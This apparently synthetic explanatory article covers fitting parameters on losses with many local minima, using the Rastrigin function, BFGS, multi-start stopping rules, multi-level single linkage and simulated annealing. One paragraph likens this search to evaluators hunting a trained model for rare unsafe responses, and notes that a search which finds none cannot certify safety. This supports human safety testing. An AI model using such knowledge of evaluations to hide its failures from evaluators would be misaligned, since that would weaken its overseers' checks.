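# Global Search and Local Descent on Losses with Many Minima, and the Search for Rare Unsafe Behaviour in Trained Models

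## Fitting parameters when the loss has many local minima

A mathematical model usually contains parameters, numbers that theory does not determine and that must be estimated from data. Examples include the reaction rates in a model of a cell and the weights of a neural network. Fitting the model means finding parameter values that bring its predictions close to the data. People usually do this by using a numerical method to minimise a loss, a function of the parameters that is large when the predictions are poor. Some losses have a single low point, or local minimum, which simple methods reach. Many others have several, and a method that only moves downhill stops in the first one it reaches. Methods that explore more widely can find lower minima, but they need more computation. A related problem arises after training, when evaluators search an AI model for unsafe behaviour that it shows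 only rarely.

### The loss and its low points

Suppose that a quantity y grows in proportion to time, y = at, and that the rate a is unknown. Two measurements give y = 2 at t = 1 and y = 3 at t = 2. No single a fits both, so the method of least squares adds up the squared errors:

L(a) = (a − 2)² + (2a − 3)² = 5a² − 16a + 13.

This loss is smallest at a = 1.6, where it equals 0.2. The gradient is the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, here the single number 10a − 16. At a = 0 the gradient is −16, so raising a lowers the loss. At a = 1.6 the gradient is zero. Gradient descent repeatedly moves the parameters against the gradient.

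A local minimum is a point whose loss is no higher than that of any nearby point. A global minimum has the lowest loss in the whole search space. The two coincide in the example because the loss is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. In symbols, f(αx + (1 − α)y) ≤ αf(x) + (1 − α)f(y) for all points x and y and every α between 0 and 1. Every local minimum of a convex loss is global, because if x were a local minimum and a distant point y had a lower loss, the line from x to y on the graph would slope down from the start. The graph lies on or below that line, so points right beside x would have a lower loss than x, and x would not be a local minimum.

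For models that are linear in their parameters, least squares hardly needs a search. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in their textbook on convex optimization, reduce the problem to a set of linear equations, which a computer solves in time roughly proportional to n²k for n parameters and k measurements. They are much less hopeful about nonconvex problems, where a straight line between two points on the function's graph can dip below the graph. Some of these are extremely challenging even with only ten variables.

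A single parameter can make a loss nonconvex. If an engineer fits a sine wave of known frequency and phase to a recording, the squared error is a convex function of the amplitude. If the frequency is also unknown, the error rises and falls in ripples as the trial frequency changes. *Sinusoidal Frequency Estimation by Gradient Descent* (Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas, 2022) plots this error for a recording of 32 samples and finds local minima across the whole range of frequencies. Descent reaches the right frequency only if it starts inside the main dip. A longer recording doesn't solve this, because at 2,048 samples the ripples are smaller but the loss is nearly flat away from the answer, so the gradient gives little indication of which way to move. Descent worked far better when the paper replaced each sine wave with a complex number whose powers trace a decaying oscillation, which shows that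 the difficulty came at least partly from how the model was first written, and not from the data.

A point where the gradient is zero may not be even a local minimum. D2L's online textbook chapter *Optimization and Deep Learning* gives the standard counterexample, x² − y² at the origin. The surface curves upwards along x and downwards along y, which makes the origin a saddle point. Descent slows near it because the gradient is close to zero, although there are lower points nearby.

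Every local minimum has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which a given descent method converges to it. The basin depends on the method as well as the loss, because a method that takes long steps can jump over a ridge that would stop a method that takes shorter steps.

### A standard test: the Rastrigin function

Researchers compare search methods on artificial functions whose minima they know in advance. One of the most common is the Rastrigin function, which in d dimensions is

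f(x) = 10d + Σ (xᵢ² − 10 cos 2πxᵢ),

where the sum runs over the d coordinates. MathWorld's *Rastrigin Function* gives the usual search region as the box in which every coordinate lies between −5.12 and 5.12. The squared terms form a wide bowl, and the cosines cover it with regular dents. The global minimum is at the origin, where f = 0.

In one dimension the slope is 2x + 20π sin 2πx, which is zero where sin 2πx = −x/(10π). Inside the box the right-hand side is at most 0.163 in size, so the 21 solutions lie close to the multiples of one half, where the sine is zero. Eleven are minima, close to the whole numbers from −5 to 5, and the other ten are maxima between them. The best false minima are at about ±0.995 and have a loss of about 0.995. The maxima between them and the origin, at about ±0.503, have a loss of 20.25. A search at one of these false minima would have to accept a rise of more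 than 19 to improve the loss by less than 1, which a method that only goes downhill never does.

In d dimensions, a point is a minimum only if every coordinate is at one of its 11 one-dimensional minima, so there are 11^d minima. Points with minima in some coordinates and maxima in others are saddle points. The two-dimensional function has 121 minima, 100 maxima and 220 saddle points.

The basin counts follow from the same structure. Under gradient descent with very small steps, each coordinate moves independently, so the basin of the global minimum is the cube in which every coordinate lies between −0.503 and 0.503. That interval is 1.005 wide, and the box is 10.24 wide. A uniformly random starting point lands in the right basin with a probability of about 0.098 in one dimension and 0.098^d in d dimensions.

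| Dimensions | Local minima, including the global one | Chance that a random start lies in the global basin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 0.098 |
| 2 | 121 | 0.0096 |
| 3 | 1,331 | 0.00095 |
| 5 | 161,051 | 9 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 | 25,937,424,601 | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ |

These probabilities depend on the search box as much as on the function. Doubling the box's width doesn't change the size of the central basin, so the chance of starting in that basin halves in one dimension and falls by a factor of 1,024 in ten. Kreutz (2019) argues in *Guidelines for benchmarking of optimization-based approaches for fitting mathematical models* that in real fitting problems too, how often a method finds the global optimum depends largely on the size of the search space the user chose and where the search started.

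The plain Rastrigin function is also easier than the table suggests, for anyone who knows its structure. It is separable, so a search can treat each coordinate on its own, which replaces one search among 26 billion minima with ten searches among 11. Its best minimum is at the exact centre of the box, so a method biased towards the centre would look better than it is. *Function definitions* (Finck, Hansen and colleagues, 2009) includes a version that moves the best minimum to a random place, rotates the axes to destroy separability and distorts the regular grid of minima. Results on that version deserve more trust. It still keeps the underlying bowl, though, so the minima tend to get lower towards the best one, which helps a search and may not be true of a real loss.

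### Counting the cost

A one-in-ten chance of success is no obstacle if each try takes little computation. This field measures computation in evaluations, each of which computes the function being searched once. Hansen, Auger and colleagues (2016), in *COCO*, a guide to a platform for comparing optimizers, argue for counting evaluations rather than processor time, because processor time also depends on the programming language, coding style and machine. They also recommend fixing a target loss and counting the evaluations needed to reach it. These counts support statements such as "A is seven times faster than B". If A instead reaches half B's loss after a fixed number of evaluations, the ratio is harder to interpret, because nobody knows in advance how much harder the further reduction was to achieve.

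The time needed to evaluate a loss varies greatly. The Rastrigin function takes almost no time to evaluate. In the biological models that Kreutz discusses, each evaluation requires numerically solving a system of differential equations for every experimental condition in the data. Computing gradients takes additional time. The crudest method is to change each parameter slightly in turn and recompute the loss, which requires one extra evaluation per parameter.

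### Three difficulties that look alike

A poor fit does not prove that the method stopped in a local minimum, because two other problems produce similar symptoms. Wider exploration solves neither of them.

One difficulty is ill-conditioning. The loss may have a single minimum at the bottom of a long, narrow valley with steep walls and an almost level floor. Gradient steps short enough to avoid overshooting between the walls make hardly any progress along the floor, and a user who stops the run early may mistake the stopping point for a minimum. The usual example is the two-variable Rosenbrock function, 100(x² − y)² + (x − 1)², whose only minimum lies in a curved valley at (1, 1). Ill-conditioning is measured by the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest. At (1, 1) that ratio is about 2,500, so the contour lines there are ellipses some 50 times as long as they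 are wide. Finck and colleagues include functions with a ratio of about a million in their collection, and report practical problems where it reached ten billion. The plain Rastrigin function has a ratio of exactly 1 at its global minimum, so it tests the difficulty with many minima fairly cleanly, without testing ill-conditioning. Restarting from another point on the Rosenbrock function only leads back into the same valley, but a method that takes account of curvature helps.

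The other difficulty is non-identifiability, where many different parameter values fit the data equally well. Kreutz's example is a substance that a cell produces at a rate k_prod and breaks down at a rate k_deg times the amount present. The amount eventually settles at k_prod/k_deg, where production and breakdown balance. If an experimenter measures only this settled amount and finds 5, then k_prod = 10 and k_deg = 2 fit perfectly, but so do 5 and 1, or 1 and 0.2. The loss (k_prod/k_deg − 5)² is zero along a line, and no optimizer can pick out the true pair, because the data don't determine it. An earlier measurement would distinguish the pairs, because an amount that starts at zero reaches half its final level after 0.35 time units with the first pair and after 3.5 with the last.

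In practice, separate local minima, unfinished runs and flat sets of equally good answers are hard to tell apart. Kreutz considers several runs that end at different parameter values. If their losses differ, the runs may have found separate local minima, or some may not have finished. If their losses agree, the runs may have reached a flat set of equally good answers, but equally deep minima and unfinished runs remain possible. Kreutz found no reliable way to separate these cases when the computer can evaluate the loss and its derivatives only to limited accuracy.

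Nonconvexity and ill-conditioning need different remedies. In *Robust and efficient parameter estimation in dynamic models of biological systems*, Gábor and Banga (2015) use global search to deal with nonconvexity and regularization to deal with ill-conditioning, a term they extend to cover parameters that the data barely determine. Regularization adds a penalty to the loss to favour plausible parameter values. They also note that a scientist who misdiagnoses the problem may reject a correct biological mechanism because the model did not fit, when the optimizer had stopped in a poor local minimum.

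### What exploration buys

Local descent starts from one point and moves downhill until it can go no lower. Repeated local descent, or multi-start, does this from many starting points and keeps the best result. A theorem in *Greedy sign-based box splitting* (2026) shows that if the right basin fills a fraction p of the box, about ln(1/δ)/p random starts are enough to keep the chance of missing it to δ. Global random search moves around the whole space partly at random, and may pass through worse points on the way to better ones.

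More exploration improves the chance of reaching the right basin but does little for precision once the search is there. Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026), in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin*, analysed a scheme that explores by random motion and then finishes with pure descent. They found that the computation required splits into separate terms for exploration and descent. Each further decimal place of accuracy adds only a fixed amount of descent, but the exploration term, for a fixed number of random explorers, grows exponentially with the height of the barriers between basins. Nearly all the difficulty therefore lies in deciding how much to explore and how.

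The same question arises when searching a trained model for rare failures, meaning responses that match a stated description of unsafe behaviour. Boyd and Vandenberghe discuss a similar, older problem, the search for the worst case in a safety-critical design. A local method can show that a design is unreliable by finding conditions under which it fails, but finding none does not certify that the design is safe, because worse conditions may exist where the method did not look. A global method could certify this, but the computation required grows exponentially with the size of the problem in the worst case. An evaluator of a language model faces the same asymmetry, but must search over text, where it is not obvious that anything like a basin exists. The evaluator may also need to know how often a failure occurs in ordinary use, and a method that steers towards failures will encounter them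 far more often than users do.

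## Quasi-Newton descent and repeated starts

Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current point, so it makes slow progress along a narrow valley. Newton's method also uses the curvature, which lets it take long steps along the valley floor and short ones across it, but it needs every second derivative of the loss. Quasi-Newton methods estimate the curvature from the gradients that descent already computes. The most popular is BFGS, named after Broyden, Fletcher, Goldfarb and Shanno. It usually reaches a minimum in few evaluations, but that minimum may not be the lowest, so multi-start repeats the descent from other starting points.

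### How BFGS chooses a step

The textbook chapter *Quasi-Newton Methods* derives BFGS from a quadratic model of the loss. Suppose that at the current point x the loss is f and its gradient is g. The model predicts that a step p will change the loss to

m(p) = f + gᵀp + ½ pᵀBp.

Here B is a symmetric approximation to the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. BFGS keeps B positive definite, so the model curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point, at p = −Hg, where H is the inverse of B. If H is the identity matrix, this is an ordinary gradient step. A better H shortens the step in directions where the loss curves sharply and lengthens it where the loss is nearly straight.

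The model is only approximate, so the full step may overshoot. BFGS moves to x + αp, and a line search chooses the step length α by trying several values. It normally accepts a value that meets two requirements, known as the Wolfe conditions:

- The loss must fall by at least a fraction c₁ of the fall that the initial slope predicts: f(x + αp) ≤ f(x) + c₁α gᵀp. This is the Armijo condition.
- The slope along the step must have become less steeply downhill: g₊ᵀp ≥ c₂ gᵀp, where g₊ is the gradient at the new point. This rules out very short steps.

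Common values are c₁ = 10⁻⁴ and c₂ = 0.9, which make both tests easy to pass. The line search tries α = 1 first, because near a well-behaved minimum the full step passes both tests and the method then converges quickly.

After the step, BFGS updates H. Let s be the step just taken and y the change in the gradient. The new matrix H₊ must satisfy the secant condition, H₊y = s, so that the new model agrees with the gradient at both ends of the step. With more than one parameter, infinitely many matrices do this. BFGS takes the symmetric one closest to the old H, under a suitable measure of distance:

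H₊ = (I − ρsyᵀ) H (I − ρysᵀ) + ρssᵀ, where ρ = 1/(yᵀs).

Multiplying both sides by y confirms the secant condition, since the bracket to the right of H maps y to zero and the last term maps it to s. The formula keeps H positive definite as long as yᵀs is positive. On a nonconvex loss, an arbitrary step can make yᵀs negative, but the second Wolfe condition rules this out.

The chapter compares three methods on the Rosenbrock function from the starting point (−1.2, 1). Gradient descent took 5,264 iterations to reduce the gradient to 10⁻⁵, BFGS took 34 and Newton's method took 21.

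The matrix H has n² entries for n parameters, which is too many for large models. With a million parameters, H has a trillion entries, or about half that if the program uses its symmetry. The limited-memory version, L-BFGS, never forms the matrix. As Liu and Nocedal describe in *On the Limited Memory BFGS Method for Large Scale Optimization*, it stores the last m pairs of s and y, discards the oldest pair when a new one arrives, and computes the product Hg from the stored pairs. With m = 10, a million parameters require 20 million stored numbers. In their tests, full BFGS usually needed the fewest evaluations, and storing more pairs usually brought L-BFGS closer to it, though the gains were modest once m was large.

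### What theory guarantees

Powell proved that BFGS with a Wolfe line search converges to the minimum on convex losses. Liu and Nocedal proved the same for L-BFGS on uniformly convex losses, whose curvature never falls below some positive constant.

On other losses, the main result is Zoutendijk's theorem, which applies when the loss has a lower bound and its gradient changes at a limited rate. Let gₖ be the gradient at step k, and θₖ the angle between that step and the direction of steepest descent. With a Wolfe line search, the sum of cos²θₖ‖gₖ‖² over all steps is finite. If the cosines stay above some positive number, the gradients must shrink towards zero, so the run approaches a stationary state. That state could still be a saddle point or a bad minimum.

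The cosines in BFGS can approach zero. Diao (2026), in *Counterexamples for BFGS-type methods under arbitrary strong Wolfe constants*, constructs a smooth function of two variables, bounded below, on which BFGS and L-BFGS take steps of length 1 for ever while the gradient's length also stays exactly 1. The steps turn almost at right angles to the gradient, with cosines of 1, 0.71, 0.38, 0.20 and so on, roughly halving each time, so the sum in Zoutendijk's theorem stays finite. The loss falls by less and less as the points move off to infinity. Diao's construction covers every choice of c₁ and c₂ with c₁ below c₂, whereas Dai's 2002 counterexample worked only for small values of c₁ and used a function with no lower bound.

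This failure requires at least two dimensions, because on a line every descent step points in the steepest descent direction. It also requires a function designed for the purpose, so it is little evidence of how often BFGS fails in practice. Users who want guaranteed convergence can change the update. *Using gradient directions to get global convergence of Newton-type methods* (2020) describes two variants by Li and Fukushima that provably converge without convexity. One uses a modified y, and the other uses a cautious rule for updating the matrix.

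### A run that ends at the wrong minimum

The one-dimensional Rastrigin function, 10 + x² − 10 cos 2πx, is simple enough that BFGS can be worked by hand. In one dimension H is a single number, and the secant condition sets it to s/y, the last step divided by the change in slope. In this example, the run starts at x = 3.9 with H = 1, and the line search halves the step until the Armijo condition holds.

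The slope at x = 3.9 is −29.13, so the first trial step goes 29.13 to the right, to x = 33.03. This point is far outside the usual search box, and the loss there is above 1,000. The line search halves the step eight times before it reaches a point with a lower loss than the start. After that, the curvature estimate is good and the line search accepts every full step.

| Step | x | Loss | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
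| 0 | 3.9000 | 17.120 | −29.13 |
| 1 | 4.0138 | 16.148 | 13.47 |
| 2 | 3.9778 | 15.920 | −0.77 |
| 3 | 3.9798 | 15.919 | −0.005 |

The run has evaluated the loss at 12 points, nine of them during the first step, and located the local minimum near 3.98 to four decimal places. The loss there is about 15.9, compared with 0 at the global minimum at the origin.

People often call such a run trapped, and in one sense it is, because the slope at the minimum is zero and so the step −Hg is zero whatever the value of H. The next minimum towards the origin has a loss of 8.95, but the loss rises to 32.3 near x = 3.52 on the way there.

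A start at x = 4.2 gives a different result, although gradient descent with very small steps would go from there to the same minimum near 3.98. The slope at 4.2 is 68.16 and the loss is 24.55. The line search tries −63.96, −29.88, −12.84 and −4.32, and rejects them all because the loss is higher at each. It accepts the fifth trial, at −0.06, where the loss is 0.70, and the run goes on to the global minimum.

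That success was due to a lucky step length. Some software lets the user set the length of the first step, and when it is 0.1, the run from 4.2 ends at 3.98 instead. A long early step can just as easily carry a run out of the best basin, if it lands at a lower loss than the starting point. Whether a run is trapped therefore depends partly on its settings, and the basin of a minimum under BFGS may be split into several separate pieces.

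### Minimum or early stop?

In the Rastrigin example the answer is known, but in a real fit the user sees only that the run stopped. It may have stopped because it reached an iteration limit or its steps became very small, and neither shows that it reached a minimum. In the Rosenbrock comparison, the last four iterations of gradient descent reduced the distance to the solution only from 0.0001827 to 0.0001823. With a limit of 1,000 iterations, the same run would have stopped before reaching the function's only minimum.

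A user could test whether a run has reached a local minimum by checking that the gradient is zero and that the loss curves upwards in every direction. Kreutz warns that these checks are unreliable when the computer evaluates the loss only to limited accuracy. A small gradient or a slight downward curvature may then be mostly numerical error, so an unfinished run can look the same as one that has reached a local minimum.

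A common diagnostic for repeated runs is to sort their final losses from lowest to highest and plot them. Runs that reached the same minimum have almost equal losses, so they form a flat step in the plot. Unfinished runs stop at different losses and tend to form a slope. If 100 random starts on the one-dimensional Rastrigin function each descend carefully within their own basin, the plot should have six flat steps, with about ten runs at 0, about 20 at each of 0.995, 3.98, 8.95 and 15.92, and about 12 at 24.87.

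When runs from widely separated starts reach the same lowest loss, it is probably a real minimum, though this is weaker evidence that no lower minimum exists. When only one run reaches the lowest loss, the user can continue the best few runs with stricter stopping rules. The loss will barely change in runs that had already converged. In the others it will drop, and may settle at a value that several runs share.

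Runs with the same final loss can still have ended at different parameter values. For example, the Rastrigin plot has six steps but the function has 11 minima, because the minima at x and −x have the same loss.

The size of a step in the plot also depends on how close two losses must be to count as equal. Kreutz advises checking how results change with this threshold, and setting it so that a run counts as converged only if its fit agrees with the data to within measurement error.

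With a fixed amount of computing time, longer runs mean fewer runs. Kreutz recommends comparing settings by the expected computing time per converged run. Suppose ten-minute runs converge 35% of the time and two-minute runs converge 5% of the time. The long runs take about 29 minutes per success and the short ones take 40, so the longer runs are better here.

### How many starts

If the right basin fills a fraction p of the search region, a uniformly random start misses it with probability 1 − p. Independent starts all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To succeed with probability a, a user needs (1 − p)ⁿ to be at most 1 − a, which gives

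n = ln(1 − a) / ln(1 − p),

rounded up. For a 99% chance of success, a basin that fills 35% of the region needs 11 starts and one that fills 10% needs 44. A basin that fills one millionth of the region needs about 4.6 million. For small p the formula is close to the rule ln(1/δ)/p given earlier, with δ = 1 − a.

The formula explains why multi-start can take very little computation or be impractical. Eleven runs of BFGS take little computation for most models, and because the runs are independent, they can go to separate processors. Retraining a neural network with several random seeds applies the same idea but takes much more computation. On the Rastrigin function, however, the number of starts needed for 99% success rises from 45 in one dimension to about half a million in five.

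The user seldom knows p. Balsa-Canto, Peifer and colleagues (2008) make this their main criticism of multi-start in *Hybrid optimization method with general switching strategy for parameter estimation*. They argue that nobody can tell beforehand how many starts a problem needs, and that in most biological models local methods reach the global minimum only when started from a rather small part of the space. Raue and colleagues measured basin fractions in such models, and a later section discusses their results.

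The choice of starting points changes p. Suppose a reaction rate could lie anywhere between 0.001 and 1,000. If the starts are uniform on that range, 99.9% have a rate above 1, compared with half if they are uniform in the logarithm of the rate. Kreutz notes that several studies recommend the logarithmic scale for fitting. The choice of scale matters because the unknown parameters often span several orders of magnitude.

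Independent random starts also leave gaps. If ten starts fall at random on a range with ten equal intervals, they miss about 35% of the intervals on average. Latin hypercube sampling prevents this by dividing each parameter's range into n equal intervals for n starts, using each interval exactly once, and matching the intervals of different parameters at random. The starts cover each parameter's range evenly but miss most combinations of intervals. With two parameters and ten starts, they occupy ten of the 100 cells, and with ten parameters they occupy ten of ten billion. Latin hypercube sampling helps most when one or two parameters largely determine which basin a run falls into. The formula for n is only approximate with this method, because the starts are not independent.

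### Minima that no run has found

After 100 runs, a user might have found six different minima and want to know whether to continue. This is like estimating how many species live in a forest from the animals caught so far. Boender and Rinnooy Kan, in *Bayesian Stopping Rules for Multistart Global Optimization Methods*, solve the problem by treating each run as a random draw, where the probability of reaching a given minimum equals its basin's share of the search region.

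The draws alone don't give a usable estimate of the number of minima. Whatever the results, the number that makes them most probable is infinite. Boender and Rinnooy Kan therefore add prior assumptions, namely that every number of minima is equally likely and that every way of dividing the region among the basins is equally likely. Bayes' theorem then gives simple formulas. If n runs have found w different minima, the expected total number of minima is

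w(n − 1) / (n − w − 2).

For n = 100 and w = 6, the estimate is 6 × 99/92, or about 6.46. Their simplest rule is to stop when the estimate rounds to the number of minima already found. Since 6.46 rounds to 6, the user would stop.

Two other formulas from the same analysis show how much risk remains. The basins of the minima already found cover an expected share of the region equal to

(n − w − 1)(n + w) / (n(n − 1)),

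which is 99.6% here. The next run therefore has a chance of about 0.42%, or one in 236, of finding something new. The probability that the user has found every minimum is the product of (n − 1 − i)/(n − 1 + i) for i from 1 to w, which is only about 0.65. So the rule stops the search while there is still roughly one chance in three that at least one minimum is missing, though any missing ones probably have small basins.

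A minimum with a small basin still matters if the aim is to find the lowest loss. Suppose a function has one broad basin and a much deeper minimum whose basin fills a millionth of the region. A hundred random starts would almost certainly all end in the broad basin. The formulas would give an expected total of 1.02 minima and a 98% chance that none was missing. Most of that confidence comes from the prior, under which such a lopsided division of the region is unlikely. Boender and Rinnooy Kan say that the uniform prior is inappropriate for a user who has specific information about the loss.

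The formulas also don't account for how often each minimum appeared. They give the same answer whether the six minima appeared about 17 times each or one appeared 95 times and the other five once each. The second pattern should worry a user more, because one run in twenty reached a minimum that no other run reached.

The answer also depends on how the user tells minima apart. A hundred runs on the one-dimensional Rastrigin function would probably find all 11 minima, but a user who distinguished them only by loss would count six, get an estimate of 6.46 and stop. Counting by position gives 11 and an estimate of 12.5, so the user would continue. Unfinished runs can inflate the count. If they made 100 runs appear to find 30 different minima, the estimate would be about 44, however few minima really existed.

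The rule stops the search only when the number of runs, n, exceeds 2w² + 3w + 2, where w is the number of distinct minima found. Finding six minima takes at least 93 runs, and finding all 121 minima of the two-dimensional Rastrigin function takes at least 29,648. As the number of minima grows, finding all of them quickly becomes impractical, even when it is still practical to find the best one.

Boender and Rinnooy Kan also derive rules that weigh the effort of further runs against the harm of missing a minimum. One rule continues only while the chance of finding a new minimum is greater than 1/c, where c is the value of a new minimum measured in local searches. After 100 runs and six minima, this rule continues only if another minimum would be worth more than 236 searches. They tried four such rules on seven standard test functions with between two and ten minima. The number of runs had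 to roughly double for each new minimum. On the function with ten minima, only the rule that penalised any omission ran long enough to find a minimum that the others missed, and it then ran for twice as long as it needed to. Later criteria include three presented in *Stopping Rules for Box-Constrained Stochastic Global Optimization* (2007), one of which is based on how much of the search region the runs have covered.

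### Avoiding repeated discoveries

In the example of 100 runs and six minima, 94 runs ended at a minimum that another run had already found. Multi-level single linkage tries to avoid most of that waste by deciding which starting points deserve a local search. Rinnooy Kan and Timmer, in *The Multi Level Single Linkage Method for Unconstrained and Constrained Global Optimization*, describe the procedure:

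1. Draw a batch of random points, add them to all earlier ones and evaluate the loss at each new point.
2. For every point, look for a lower sampled point or a known minimum within a critical distance r.
3. If there is none, start a local search from the point. If there is one, skip the point.
4. Reduce r as the sample grows, and repeat.

A point with a lower neighbour probably lies on a slope that runs down through that neighbour, so a local search from it would probably repeat an earlier result. A point lower than all its neighbours may be near the bottom of a new basin. Comparing points this way requires one evaluation per sampled point, whereas a local search requires many.

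The critical distance r affects how many local searches the method starts. Rinnooy Kan and Timmer choose r so that a ball of that radius fills a fraction σ ln(M)/M of the search region, where M is the number of points sampled so far and σ is a constant. As M grows, the ball shrinks, but the expected number of sampled points inside it slowly rises. Their second report, *Stochastic Global Optimization Methods Part II*, proves that with this choice the method eventually finds every local minimum with probability 1. If σ is greater than 4, the total number of local searches stays finite even if sampling never ends.

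At any finite stage, the method can skip a point that would have led to a new minimum. From a point high on a ridge, one downhill path may lead to a known minimum and another to an unknown one, and the lower neighbour that makes the method skip the point may lie on the path to the known one. Rinnooy Kan and Timmer therefore promise success only in the long run. They use the rule for unseen minima described above to decide when to stop the search.

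On the seven standard functions, multi-level single linkage needed between 148 and 564 evaluations on average, though it missed the global minimum in one of four runs on one function. Among rivals that found every global minimum, the one that used the fewest evaluations needed 1.5 to 3.7 times as many. Another rival used fewer evaluations than multi-level single linkage on some functions, but missed the global minimum on four of the seven. These functions have at most ten minima, so the results are weak evidence about losses with thousands.

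The formula for r suggests that the saving shrinks as the number of parameters grows. With σ = 4 and 1,000 sampled points, the ball of radius r must fill 2.8% of the region. That makes r about 1.4% of the box's width in one dimension and about 64% in ten. On the Rastrigin function, where neighbouring minima are about 1 apart, these radii are 0.14 and 6.5. In ten dimensions, almost every sampled point then has a lower neighbour within r, in a different basin, so the method starts very few local searches and skips points in basins it has never explored.

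## How simulated annealing crosses barriers

Multi-start and multi-level single linkage choose where each descent begins, but the descent never goes uphill. Simulated annealing sometimes moves uphill at random, and does so less often as the run continues. It is named after annealing in metallurgy, where slow cooling lets the atoms of a hot metal settle into a regular crystal, while sudden cooling leaves defects. Kirkpatrick, Gelatt and Vecchi (1983), in *Optimization by Simulated Annealing*, compared ordinary descent to sudden cooling and proposed imitating slow cooling instead.

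### The Metropolis rule

Simulated annealing uses a rule that Metropolis and colleagues published in 1953 for simulating atoms at a fixed temperature. The loss replaces the energy, and the temperature T becomes a setting in the same units as the loss.

1. Choose a starting point and a high temperature.
2. Propose a new point by changing the current one at random, and evaluate its loss.
3. If the loss is no higher, move there. If it is higher by Δ, move there with probability exp(−Δ/T), and otherwise stay.
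4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the losses at this temperature settle into a steady range.
5. Lower the temperature and return to step 2. Stop when the walk no longer moves, and report the best point it visited.

The user has to set the starting temperature, the proposal size and the cooling schedule. A common way to set the starting temperature is to double it until the walk accepts at least 80% of proposals (Sumner, 1995, *Calibration of a conceptual rainfall-runoff model using simulated annealing*). The walk explores slowly if proposals are very small, and rejects nearly all of them if they are very large. Example code in the lecture notes *Metropolis method in the canonical ensemble and simulated annealing* makes the proposal size proportional to √T. This suits a bowl-shaped minimum, where the loss rises with the square of the distance, so a typical proposal raises the loss by an amount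 proportional to T. Sumner recommends switching to a local method once the walk is in the right basin.

The lecture notes also reproduce an example from the 1983 paper, in which a salesman needs a short route through cities grouped in nine clusters. Annealing settled the large-scale structure of the route first and the details later. At T = 1.2, the route within each cluster was still disordered, but long trips between clusters were already becoming rare. Below T = 0.4, the trips between clusters no longer changed, but the route within each cluster kept improving.

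### Height and distance

Suppose the walk must climb a barrier of height 5. If a single proposal covers the whole climb, the walk accepts it with probability e⁻⁵ at T = 1, or about once in 150 tries, and with probability e⁻¹⁰ at T = 0.5, or about once in 22,000.

At T = 1, the walk accepts a rise of 1 37% of the time. To cross a barrier made of five such rises, it has to climb them in sequence, and the probability of accepting five in a row is 0.37⁵, or e⁻⁵, the same as for a single rise of 5. The walk can also slip back from any point on the way up, because it accepts every downhill proposal. The table gives the average number of steps from the bottom to the top, when half of all proposals are uphill and a downhill proposal at the bottom leaves the walk where it is.

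| Barrier | Steps at T = 1 | Steps at T = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rise of 5 | 300 | 44,000 |
| Five rises of 1 | 720 | 59,000 |
| Ten rises of 0.5 | 1,900 | 110,000 |
| Ten rises of 1 | 110,000 | 1.3 billion |

At low temperatures, a barrier's height affects the crossing time far more than the number of rises does. Spreading a climb of 5 over ten rises instead of five multiplies the time by about 2.6 at T = 1 and 1.9 at T = 0.5. Doubling the height of a ten-rise barrier multiplies it by about 60 at T = 1 and 12,000 at T = 0.5.

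The height of a barrier depends on which moves the walk can make. On the one-dimensional Rastrigin function, a walk at the false minimum near 0.995 has to climb 19.25 in loss if its proposals are short. If it proposes points up to 1.5 away in either direction, about one proposal in 21 lands close enough to the origin to have a lower loss, and the walk accepts those proposals at any temperature.

Hajek (1985), in *A Tutorial Survey of Theory and Applications of Simulated Annealing*, gives an example in which crossing barriers works much better than restarting. The system has N separate components. Each has a good state with loss 0 and a poor state with loss 1, and must pass through a state with loss 2 to move between them. Descent from a random start leaves each component in the good or the poor state with equal probability, so with 50 components it gets all of them right about once in 10¹⁵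 runs. Annealing can correct one component while the others mostly stay where they are, and the barrier out of the poor state has height 1 however many components there are. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis, in *Simulated Annealing*, report that at a well-chosen constant temperature the expected time grows only as a power of N.

The Rastrigin function has a similar structure, because the barrier in each coordinate has the same height in any number of dimensions. Annealing doesn't rely on the coordinates being independent, unlike a search that treats them one at a time.

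### Hajek's theorem

Slower cooling gives the walk more chances to leave a bad minimum. Hajek's 1988 paper *Cooling Schedules for Optimal Annealing* establishes exactly how slow the cooling must be for the probability that the walk is at a global minimum to approach one.

The theorem concerns a finite set of points, each with a list of neighbours to which the walk can move. The walk must be able to get from any point to any other. If it can go from i to j without the loss exceeding some level, it must also be able to return from j to i without exceeding that level. The depth of a local minimum is the smallest climb above its loss that allows the walk to reach a point with a lower loss. Let d* be the greatest depth of any local minimum that is not global, and let Tₖ be the temperature at step k. If the temperatures never rise and tend to zero, the probability that the walk is at a global minimum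 tends to 1 if and only if

Σ exp(−d*/Tₖ) = ∞.

For the schedule Tₖ = c/log(1 + k), with the natural logarithm, this holds if and only if c is at least d*.

Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis explain the condition by treating the run as a series of attempts to escape from the deepest false minimum, each with a success probability of about exp(−d*/Tₖ). Under the logarithmic schedule, this equals (1 + k)^(−d*/c). Suppose that d* = 5 and the walk is still in the false minimum after a million steps. If c = 5, the remaining probabilities fall as 1/k. Their sum reaches 1 by about step 2.7 million and 2 by about step 7.4 million, and it keeps growing, so the walk always has further chances to escape. If c = 4, all the remaining probabilities add up to only about 0.13, so the walk has at most roughly a 13% chance of ever escaping.

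The guarantee requires extremely long runs. With c = 5, the temperature reaches 0.5 after about 22,000 steps, 0.25 after about 5 × 10⁸ and 0.1 after about 5 × 10²¹. For the one-dimensional Rastrigin function on a fine grid with short proposals, c must be about 19.25, and cooling even to T = 1 takes about 230 million steps. A user would also have to know d*, which usually requires knowing the barriers.

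For continuous parameters, the corresponding method is gradient descent with added random noise. Neural network training resembles this method because its gradients are noisy. Hajek's survey reports a proof by Geman and Hwang that a logarithmic schedule also works for this method if c is at least the difference between the highest and lowest loss. Hajek conjectured that c again only needs to be at least the depth of the deepest false minimum.

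### Freezing under practical schedules

Practical schedules cool much faster, most by multiplying the temperature by a constant slightly below 1. The sum in Hajek's theorem is then finite, so the probability of ending at a global minimum does not tend to 1 if there is any false minimum. Bertsimas and Tsitsiklis add that the theorem gives little information about useful run lengths even when its condition holds. The constants in the known bounds are often larger than the number of points in the search space, so these bounds cannot show that annealing is better than checking every point.

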